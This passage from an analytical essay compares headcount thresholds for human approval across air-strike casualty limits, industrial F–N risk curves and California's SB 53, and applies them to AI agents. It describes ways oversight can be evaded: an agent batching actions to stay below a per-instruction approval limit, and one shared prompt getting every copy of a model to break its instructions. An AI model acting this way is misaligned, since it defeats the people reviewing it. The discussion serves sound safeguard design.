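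The utilities do sometimes matter. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time when they could answer freely. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), models' preferences predicted whom they advised people to donate to and what they refused to do, but had little consistent effect on how well they performed tasks. Asking a human for approval is a decision about whether to go ahead, which is closer to a refusal than to writing a better essay, so a model's preferences may matter more for oversight than the essay experiment suggests.

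*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices in the final round of several games, where they had no later moves to plan for, with predictions based on preferences fitted to their answers. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves. Errors about other players' payoffs and the environment varied by game and model. An organisation that wants to know when its agent will ask for help should therefore test the agent on realistic actions, varying only the number of people affected.

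### Leaving the decision to the agent

Suppose an agent judged the stakes of its actions on a logarithmic curve. The fitted utilities have no natural zero, so we need a starting point. If we use the harm to one person, h, as the unit, the stakes of an action affecting n people are S(n) = h·(1 + ln n). An action affecting a thousand people then has stakes of about 7.9h, and one affecting a million has stakes of about 14.8h. The agent would treat the second action as less than twice as serious, even though it affects a thousand times as many people.

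This could lead to very bad decisions about risk. A 2 per cent chance of wrongly freezing 1,000 accounts would have expected stakes of 0.158h, while a 1 per cent chance of wrongly freezing a million would have 0.148h. The agent would be slightly more inclined to ask about the first action, even though the first would wrongly freeze 20 accounts on average and the second would wrongly freeze 10,000.

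The curve would also make the agent's trigger unstable. Suppose we set it so that the agent asks when more than 10,000 people are affected. If the agent underestimates the harm to each person by 20 per cent, it won't ask until about 128,000 people are affected. If it overestimates the harm by 20 per cent, it will start asking at about 1,800. With a linear rule, the same two errors would move the trigger only to 12,500 and about 8,300. Since irrelevant details can change a model's moral judgments, errors of this size seem likely.

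There is no proof that an agent would behave this way, and the money study suggests that some models handle quantities well when they can compare them. An organisation could make such comparisons easier by putting reference cases in the agent's instructions, such as holds on 100, 10,000 and a million accounts. It could also tell the agent to multiply the harm per person by the number of people affected, since the charity experiments suggest that specific instructions work better than general ones. But the agent would still have to follow the instructions every time, including when it gets the number from a picture.

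A headcount rule outside the model does not depend on the wording of the task, the order of the options or the language of the prompt. Before an instruction runs, ordinary software counts the accounts it would change and, if there are more than 10,000, blocks it until an employee approves. An engineer can test the rule by submitting one batch of 9,999 accounts and another of 10,001, but a model that correctly stops for approval today might not do so next week.

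The software can count only what is in its records. It would count a frozen joint account once even if a family of five depends on it, and it would let through 9,999 frozen benefit payments while stopping 10,001 harmless reminders. The agent is more useful here because it can read a customer's messages and notice that someone needs money for medicine. It makes sense for the agent to estimate how bad the harm would be for one person, and for the software to supply the headcount and multiply. The agent should also be free to ask for a review below the limit, but not to skip one above it.

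## Civilian casualty limits in air strikes: approval set by a headcount

An air strike always needed someone's approval, and for years the US military used a headcount rule to determine who had to give it. Before a strike, analysts estimated how many civilians it would kill or injure. If the estimate was above a set number, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the commander needed approval from someone more senior.

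The law of war forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it doesn't set a number. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, said there is no table in which a tank is worth two civilian casualties.

### From estimate to approval

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out the procedure. Analysts first ask whether they can identify the target with "reasonable certainty" as a legitimate military one. They then check for civilians or protected buildings within range of the weapon, and ask whether another weapon or method of attack would spare them. If neither would, they estimate how many people the strike would kill or injure and determine whether a higher level of command must make the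 decision.

The estimate has up to five levels. If the risk at one level is low, the strike can go ahead under that level's restrictions. If it is high, analysts move to the next level, where the restrictions are tighter. At the fourth, for example, a guided bomb generally has to explode underground or inside the target building. Analysts count people only at the fifth level, mostly when some harm to civilians looks unavoidable. For each nearby building or open area, they calculate

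casualties = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Analysts take the number of people in a building from tables for each building type, by day and by night, unless they have better information. For a nearby building, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of it is within the inner half of the weapon's hazard radius, and 0.25 if it is only in the outer half.

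Suppose a strike would affect 2,000 square feet of a block of flats, and the table lists five people per 1,000 square feet at night. The estimate is ten casualties if the block is close to the target. If it is further away, the estimate is 2.5, which analysts round up to three. With a cut-off value of five, the night strike needs higher approval only if the block is close. If the table lists two people per 1,000 square feet during the day, the estimate for the close block falls to four, and a daytime strike doesn't need higher approval. The rule therefore gives commanders a reason to choose a time or weapon that puts fewer people in danger.

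By default, a strike expected to kill more civilians than the limit needed approval from the defense secretary or the president, but orders could delegate that authority. Former practitioners writing in Just Security give an example in which a strike expected to kill two civilians would go to a one-star commander instead of a lower-ranking targeting team. The reviewer's rank could therefore rise in steps with the expected death toll.

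### What the limits were

The military usually kept the values secret, so most of the known figures come from leaks and interviews.

| Campaign or target | Reported cut-off value |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Iraq, after 2010 | 6 |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge | as low as 1 |
| Islamic State, most targets at first | 0 |
| Islamic State in Iraq, later | 5 |
| Osama bin Laden | 30 |
| A low-level commander | typically 0 |

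The last two figures come from Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State and spoke to the trade publication Defense Daily. In the formula r·p·S(n) > c, the cost of review, c, includes whatever is lost by waiting. If a very important target might escape while a commander calls Washington, c is high and the trigger point rises. This could explain the higher limit for bin Laden even if the lives of the civilians near him count just as much as anyone else's. Politics also affected the limits. According to BuzzFeed News, the limit in Afghanistan was low because the war was controversial and officials in Washington feared a backlash.

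### When a limit becomes a permission

Gersten traces the values to the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. A Predator drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him weren't civilians. Omar drove away. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, then agreed on values in advance so that lawyers couldn't hold up a commander whose strike was below the limit. By this account, the values were meant to permit strikes as well as restrain them.

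A US intelligence official told BuzzFeed News that he or she had asked a drone team how they decided when too many civilians were present. A soldier replied that they could shoot as long as the number was "under 10". The story is second-hand, but it shows how easy it is to mistake a threshold for review for permission to strike. An estimate below the cut-off means only that nobody more senior has to review the strike. The commander still has to decide whether nine deaths would be excessive for that target. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it is told to ask before freezing more than 10,000 accounts and treats freezing 9,999 as approved.

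Review above the limit may not have changed much either. Gersten said he sometimes woke the head of Central Command at night to request a value of 15, and that the answer was yes "100 times out of 100". This suggests that r, the share of failures that review prevents, is close to zero, but Gersten presumably asked only when he thought a strike was justified, and having to wake a general may have put him off weaker requests. Measuring r would also require knowing how many strikes commanders changed or dropped to avoid asking.

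### Why the Pentagon dropped the value

The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it hadn't found them "either effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises the Dutch civilian protection group PAX, says a broader approach has replaced them, covering training, planning, casualty tracking, investigations and compensation. But according to the practitioners in Just Security, the authority to approve a strike still depends on how many civilian casualties the rules for that operation allow.

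Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the Joint Chiefs on human rights until 2018, defends the values because they require commanders to discuss civilian deaths before a strike and make clear who is responsible for approving them. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, says there is strong evidence that lower values lead to better outcomes for civilians. But low values usually come with other measures, such as clear orders from the top to be careful, so their separate effect is hard to determine.

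David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that the limit of zero civilian casualties used against Islamic State backfired by prolonging the war and giving the group more time to commit atrocities. Fighters who know about a strict limit can also protect themselves by staying close to civilians. Deptula objects only to very low limits.

### The near-certainty standard in Pakistan

In May 2013 President Obama announced an even stricter rule for drone strikes outside recognised war zones. Officials had to be nearly certain that they had identified the right target and that the strike would not kill or injure any civilians.

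*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) tested the effect of this standard using the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of 351 US drone strikes in Pakistan. Officials told the researchers that the standard had taken effect well before the speech, and a statistical search for sudden changes in the casualty figures pointed to July 2011. The researchers fitted one trend to the months before that date and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the two trends at that date. The method assumes that nothing else affecting civilian deaths changed suddenly at the same time.

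Civilian deaths averaged 11.9 a month before July 2011 and 1.7 afterwards. The main estimate is that the standard prevented about 12 deaths a month, and a simulation puts the total prevented at 320. These estimates are uncertain. On the most cautious test, the monthly estimate has a p-value of 0.069, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. When the researchers used four years of data on each side of the date instead of 22 months, the estimate fell to 8.5 deaths a month, with a p-value of 0.144. They also found no significant break when they looked at individual strikes. Because they chose the date partly from the casualty figures, they were more likely to find a drop there.

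Fewer strikes explain only part of the decline. The average fell from 5.2 to 3.2 strikes a month. If civilian deaths per strike had stayed the same, monthly deaths would have fallen to about 7.3, but they fell to 1.7. The strikes therefore also became less deadly to civilians, though better technology or different targets may have contributed to that change.

The standard did not cover the much larger campaign against Islamic State. Dilanian (2014) reported in *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria* that the White House's legal reason was that Iraq and Syria were areas of active hostilities. The practical reason was that the rule was too restrictive for a conventional bombing campaign. The government therefore applied its strictest trigger where there were a few strikes a month and dropped it where there were many more.

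### People missing from the estimate

A headcount rule can't work if the estimate is wrong. On 17 March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers in a building in Mosul killed more than 100 civilians. The Pentagon said the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A lower cut-off would have made no difference, because the estimate didn't include these civilians.

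The methodology also deliberately excludes passers-by whose presence analysts can't predict, and it assumes that weapons work as designed. The Joint Chiefs warn that the result is an estimate and that nobody should present it as an expected casualty count.

Organisations can correct such errors only if they compare their estimates with what happened. Garlasco says the Pentagon hasn't done this, partly because it stopped investigating on the ground. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation study, found that air campaigns have an inherent problem detecting civilian harm. It cites an earlier military review in which reports from outside sources accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Developers who learn about an AI agent's mistakes mainly from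 customers' complaints have a similar problem.

### A thousand strikes below the limit

Even a perfect estimate for every strike wouldn't limit the total. Suppose the cut-off value is five. A single strike with an estimate of six needs higher approval, but a commander could order 1,000 strikes with estimates of four without it, and the expected total would be 4,000 casualties. Similarly, the bank's agent that must ask before freezing more than 500 accounts with one instruction could freeze half a million without asking, by sending 1,000 instructions for 500 accounts each.

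One could reply that if each target is worth four casualties, then 1,000 such targets are worth 4,000. But that assumes that the military advantages add up as the deaths do. Killing the thousandth low-level fighter may do much less to win a war than killing the first, and nobody can judge this by looking at one strike. McNerney and colleagues recommend assessing the cumulative effect of targeting decisions after an operation. A trigger can do something similar beforehand by keeping a running total. If e₁ to e_k are the estimates for the strikes so far, including the one under consideration, higher approval is required when

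e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k > B

where B is the limit for the whole period. With B at 500 and four expected casualties per strike, the 126th strike goes to a higher level.

The Israeli military reportedly used both per-strike and daily limits in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, according to unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the military allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant marked by an AI system called Lavender, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that the military didn't use AI to identify militants and assessed each strike individually. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order in October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Another order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians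 a day in total, but commanders removed that limit within days. Military officials described the daily figure as a cap, while the legal scholar Michael Schmitt warned that officers might treat it as a quota.

People can treat a limit on the running total as permission to reach it, just as they can with a limit on each strike. How often the count resets also matters, because a cap of 500 a day allows 15,000 in a 30-day month.

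### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Maven, made by the company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, Maven also helped choose the weapons.

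A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Planners may have prepared and checked many of them before the war, so people didn't necessarily spend only 86 seconds on each. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, says the people checking targets had very little time and mistakes were bound to follow.

A per-strike trigger can still be useful at that speed. If 50 of the 1,000 targets have casualty estimates above the limit, senior commanders can concentrate on those 50. But the trigger doesn't limit total civilian casualties from the other 950, and it does nothing about targets that analysts have wrongly identified.

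One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and Iranian state media gave a higher figure. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. It was separated from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, with its own entrances and a sports field. Satellite images showed the change, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building as military.

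If planners believed the school was an empty military building, their casualty estimate would have been close to zero. Even a cut-off of zero wouldn't have sent the strike to anyone more senior. A more senior reviewer might not have helped anyway. *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a lawyer working from the same outdated records wouldn't have discovered the mistake. In that case, r in the formula is close to zero whatever the reviewer's rank.

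### What went wrong at Minab

The cause is still in dispute, and by late November the Pentagon hadn't released the findings of its investigation. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* instead blamed people, describing human reviewers who had outdated information and little reason to doubt it.

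These accounts are partly compatible, since software can repeat an old error and a person can approve it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies what the military already does.

The standard casualty estimate leaves out the chance that the target has been misidentified. Analysts first decide whether they have identified the target with reasonable certainty, then estimate casualties as if they were right. Yet the Joint Chiefs noted in 2009 that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. The estimate could include the chance of a mistake. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a building is a school with 150 people inside, the expected number of casualties is 0.01 × 150 = 1.5, which rounds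 up to two. With a limit of zero or one, the strike would need approval from a higher level.

The chance of a mistake is hard to estimate for every building, but the age of the evidence is a simple substitute. The 2009 instruction already required the images behind a casualty estimate to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if there was no sign of change. A trigger could apply the same limit to the records that identify the target, and require a fresh look at any building whose label is older. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that the targeting software already had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". If that is right, the alerts should have blocked the strike until somebody checked the intelligence.

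If one label was ten years out of date, others from the same records might have been too. A policy-level trigger could have paused every strike that relied on old labels until analysts had checked them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause after grave civilian harm. According to Torpey, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that Central Command had since tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. By then the campaign had struck more than 13,000 targets.

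## Limits on industrial disasters: when a thousand deaths at once count for more

British and Dutch officials have used a graph called an F–N curve to limit how often industrial accidents of each size are likely to happen. A safety regulator can't set a casualty limit for each decision, as the US military did for air strikes, because accidents aren't planned. The Dutch version of the curve was superlinear, meaning it treated a thousand deaths in one accident as far worse than a thousand separate deaths.

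### How the curve works

F(N) is the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. Suppose engineers find three ways a plant could kill its neighbours. A leak would kill two people once in 1,000 years, a fire would kill 20 once in 10,000 years, and a cloud of toxic gas would kill 200 once in a million years. All three accidents kill at least two people, so F(2) is the sum of their frequencies, 0.001101. Only the fire and the gas cloud kill 20 or more, so F(20) is 0.000101, and F(200) is 0.000001.

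The regulator then draws a straight line on the same graph, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The formula for this criterion line is

F(N) = L / N^α

L sets the height of the line and α its slope. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare if α is 1, and a hundred times as rare if α is 2. A plant passes if no part of its curve is above the line.

The British line began as a single point. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which treats a risk as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from studies of the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament discussed before ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions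 in COMAH*, which advised inspectors of major hazard sites until HSE withdrew it, extends the point into a line with α = 1. Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the line is F(N) = 0.01/N.

The Dutch figures come from Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a decree on the danger that hazardous sites pose to people nearby. Its points for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths lie on the line F(N) = 0.001/N², which starts at ten deaths.

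| Deaths in one accident | British line: at most once in | Dutch line: at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 50 or more | 5,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 100 or more | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |

The plant with the leak, the fire and the gas cloud easily passes the British test, because it is expected to kill 50 or more people only once in a million years. But its risks are about ten times the Dutch figures for both 10 and 100 deaths.

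That wouldn't have closed the plant, because the line worked more like an oversight trigger than a ban. Dutch authorities had to compare a site with these figures when deciding on a permit, and state the result in their reasons. They also had to consider how well emergency services could respond and whether people nearby could escape, and ask the regional fire service for advice. HSE also describes its criteria as guidelines, and warns that this one may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

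### Ten lives a year

Suppose one fault in a product kills one person ten times a year, and another kills 1,000 people once a century. Each costs ten lives a year on average. To compare them as a criterion line would, we multiply the frequency by N^α:

| | Frequency per year | Deaths each time | F·N | F·N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered deaths | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Rare disaster | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

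The two faults are equally bad under the British slope, but under the Dutch slope the disaster is 1,000 times worse, as it would be under the stakes function S(n) = h·n².

The Dutch line doesn't cover the scattered deaths, because it starts at ten deaths in one accident. Both countries also limit the risk to any one person, however many people are exposed. For people living near a hazardous site, the Dutch limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. But if the product has 20 million users, the scattered deaths give each of them a risk of one in two million, half the limit. A designer who copied both Dutch rules for an AI agent would therefore miss a fault that killed ten people every year in separate incidents.

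### Why deaths together might be worse

A disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes. A town that loses 1,000 people at once may also lose its teachers, its doctors and the neighbours who would have looked after the bereaved, while 1,000 deaths spread across a country leave most communities able to recover. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for Dutch local governments, describes the risk of many deaths at once as a measure of social disruption. HSE lists public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator among the effects that a count of deaths leaves out. It also favours stricter precautions when harm would be irreversible or would affect future generations.

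But public reactions don't depend only on the number of deaths. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, and the government responded by licensing adventure activities. HSE notes that the risk of death had been low, and that licences are normally for activities that could endanger large numbers of people. The response was stronger than any plausible exponent on the number of deaths would have predicted.

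Overloaded rescue services can make deaths rise faster than injuries. Suppose the hospitals near a plant can treat 50 people with severe burns at once, and that 10 per cent of treated patients and half of untreated patients die. A fire that burns 50 people kills five, while a fire that burns 500 kills 230. Ten times as many injuries lead to 46 times as many deaths. An F–N curve already includes all 230 deaths, so squaring the number of deaths to give the larger fire extra weight for this reason would count the shortage of beds twice.

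The headcount for an AI agent's action differs from a death toll because it usually measures how many people are affected, before anyone knows how badly. If a bank's staff can correct 500 wrongly frozen accounts a day, 500 customers wait half a day on average, or 250 days in total. With 10,000 frozen accounts, the average wait is ten days and the total is 100,000 days. Freezing 20 times as many accounts makes the total wait 400 times as long, so the stakes grow with the square of the headcount. This argument for a superlinear trigger applies whenever an agent can do damage faster than people can repair it, whether or not catastrophes deserve extra weight.

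For deaths, the square is much harder to justify. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, calculates what it implies if one death costs 7 million Swiss francs. An accident that killed 100 people would have to do about 69 billion francs' worth of further damage to society, and one that killed 1,000 would have to do nearly 7 trillion. With an exponent of 3, the second figure would be about 7,000 trillion, more than 70 times the annual output of the whole world. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage separately. In the notation used here, that means replacing the exponent with an extra term:

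S(n) = h·n + K(n)

K(n) is all the harm beyond that done to each person, such as a run on a bank after it freezes millions of accounts. It could be zero for small groups and rise sharply once a hospital or call centre is overwhelmed or the public loses confidence. Someone still has to estimate it, but people can debate hospital beds or lost deposits instead of an abstract exponent.

### Two systems that pass only together

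Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that criterion lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts, whatever their slope. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the proof. A system's intolerability, v, is the maximum of F(N)/C(N) over all N, where C(N) is the criterion line. The system passes if v is at most 1, and just passes if v is exactly 1. If two systems each just pass, the two together should just pass when given both allowances.

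Under the line C(N) = 1/N, a system that kills ten people once a decade just passes, and so does one that kills 100 people once a century, since 0.1 × 10 and 0.01 × 100 both equal 1. Together they have an allowance of 2/N. They cause 0.11 accidents a year that kill ten or more people, against an allowance of 0.2, a ratio of 0.55. For 100 or more deaths, the ratio is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. So v is 0.55, and the combined system seems to have almost half its allowance left, although neither system has become any safer.

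A company could exploit this by having its systems assessed together. If both systems had accidents 80 per cent more often, each would fail on its own with v = 1.8, but together they would pass with v = 0.99.

The inconsistency arises because the test looks only at the accident size where the ratio is worst and ignores the rest of the curve. Høj gives an example with the line 0.01/N. A system with a single type of accident that just touches the line causes 0.01 deaths a year on average. Another system could touch the line at every N from 1 to 1,000. We find its average by adding up F(N) over all those values:

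0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

Both systems just pass, but the second kills 7.5 times as many people.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected harm, which is the frequency of each accident multiplied by how bad it is, added up over all accidents. If badness is just the number of deaths, each of the two systems in the proof scores one death a year, and together they score two. Squaring the deaths first is equally consistent, because the systems then score 10 and 100 separately and 110 together. The proof is therefore a good reason to stop comparing curves with lines, but it doesn't settle whether a thousand deaths at once should count for more than a thousand separate ones.

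### Does the public want extra weight on disasters?

There is little evidence that the public dreads disasters, though a regulator could defend a steep line by saying that it does. Rasbash, writing about the chemical and fuel industries, saw an aversion to catastrophe in statistics on fatal fires. But fires that kill many people may be rare because they need an unusual combination of failures, so such statistics can't show what people want.

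In the war study, ten times as many deaths made a war seem only about twice as big, which is indirect evidence against catastrophe aversion. But somebody who barely notices the difference between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths might still prefer a hundred small accidents to one large one, and the study didn't test for that preference. Outcry after a real disaster is also hard to interpret, because people may be angry about negligence that the investigation uncovered.

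HSE became less confident in giving disasters extra weight. In its guidance, it notes that recent research had questioned using a mathematical formula to do so, and it tells inspectors to prefer expected deaths. HSE also had a policy of not forcing a site to reduce a risk purely because many people might die at once. Instead, operators had to pay for a safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, with each death valued at about £1.65 million in 2008. HSE mentions a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefit at the highest levels of risk. That factor is still much smaller than the weight under the Dutch slope, which counts each death in a 1,000-death accident 1,000 times.

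The Netherlands has moved away from the curve for a different reason. According to LPVL, an evaluation found that the curve didn't fit how officials and citizens think about risk. The new rules, which took effect in January 2024, use zones around a site within which a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains that authorities no longer have to use a calculated curve, but must still consider the chance that ten or more people die at once.

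### One flaw in every copy

An explosion at one chemical plant usually leaves plants in other towns unharmed. Copies of an AI model are less independent because they all run the same program. If one copy gives false information about a drug, the others probably will too, and a message that gets one copy to violate its instructions will probably work on the rest.

Suppose an AI agent sets insulin doses for 100,000 patients, with a separate copy for each, and every patient has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of dying from a wrong dose. If the copies make independent errors, about one patient dies each year. If the whole risk comes from a shared flaw, there is a one-in-100,000 chance each year that all the patients die. Both cases average one death a year. If the stakes of an event grow with the number of deaths raised to the power α, the shared flaw has m^(α−1) times the stakes of the independent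 errors, where m is the number of copies. The stakes are equal under a linear rule, where α is 1, but the shared flaw has 100,000 times the stakes if α is 2.

In reality, some of the risk will be shared and some won't. Let q be each patient's risk and β the share of it that comes from the common flaw. Taking one death as the unit, the expected stakes are

(1 − β)·m·q + β·q·m^α

Under a linear rule the stakes are 1 whatever β is, so the organisation doesn't need to know how much of the risk is shared. If α is 2 and only a thousandth of the risk is shared, the stakes are about 101, and the shared flaw accounts for 99 per cent of them. A superlinear rule therefore depends heavily on β, which is very hard to measure because years of ordinary operation would reveal the scattered errors but might never reveal the shared flaw.

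Since each copy treats only one patient, such a rule also can't work if it is applied to each decision separately. It has to apply to everyone a single cause could affect, such as all the patients whose agents will receive the same software update. A running total must likewise count people before it applies the exponent. If a bank's agent freezes 10,000 accounts in 100 equal batches, squaring each batch and adding the results gives 1 million, while squaring the full 10,000 gives 100 million. The higher figure is correct if all the batches follow from the same faulty instruction.

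Releasing an update in stages reduces the danger from shared flaws. If 1 per cent of the patients get the update first and the flaw appears before the others receive it, it can kill at most 1,000 people instead of 100,000. The linear stakes fall by 99 per cent and the squared stakes by 99.99 per cent. Staging doesn't help if the flaw stays hidden until a certain date or until an attacker finds it. A second copy of the same model won't help much as a reviewer either, since it would probably miss the same errors.

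### Numerical limits for frontier AI

In 2024, researchers began to propose similar limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. For example, a risk threshold might limit how much a model increases the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage with a cyberattack.

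Setting such a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable just because it wants to release the model. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and using risk thresholds to help set them.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer to express the limit as probability times severity per year. This rule is linear, so it treats a 10 per cent chance of 100 deaths as equal to a 0.01 per cent chance of 100,000. To give disasters extra weight, a regulator would have to set several limits that tighten faster than the death toll rises, as the Dutch did, or change the measure of severity.

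Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly set such a limit, and they think regulators should set it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object more strongly to companies deciding how much risk the public should bear. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy a technical expert's role ends with measuring the risk. The British limit came closer to this ideal, since ministers made the final judgement about Canvey Island.

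*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers still mostly relied on capability thresholds two years after the Seoul summit. It contrasts this with US aviation, where a failure that prevents a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is easier to test, but it doesn't show how likely harm is or how many people it would affect.

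Such a threshold also stays the same however many people use the model, because it depends only on whether the model has the capability. That is reasonable for help with building a weapon, since a single user could kill thousands. It is a poor fit for a flaw that does a little harm to every user, because the total harm depends mostly on the number of users.

Ziosi and colleagues also warn about measuring each model against a moving baseline, such as the developer's previous model. If every release may add 10 per cent to the risk, the risk can reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases, although no single increase looks large. A fixed limit on deaths avoids that drift, and California lawmakers have included one in their definition of a catastrophe.

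## The fifty-person line in California's AI law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, calls the act the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

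The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

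- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Like the limited-aggregation trigger, this definition sets a minimum severity and then counts the people harmed. Minor injuries never qualify, however many people suffer them. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, and the definition doesn't combine them with property damage. An incident that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would miss both thresholds, while one that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify.

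### What the line sets off

Computing power and revenue, not the fifty-person line, determine which companies the law covers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The line determines which dangers these companies must write about. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

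These duties apply to the developer, not to each decision the model makes. If an AI agent is about to do something that could injure 51 people, SB 53 doesn't require it to stop and ask anyone. A developer could identify a catastrophic risk, disclose it and release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allowed that. The line is therefore closer to a policy-level trigger than a decision-level one, and it requires the developer to provide an explanation rather than get approval.

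Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A single resulting injury is enough to require a report when a developer loses control of a model or when somebody gains unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The threshold of more than 50 victims matters mainly when a model helps with a weapon or commits a crime while still under its developer's control.

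### From 100 people to 50

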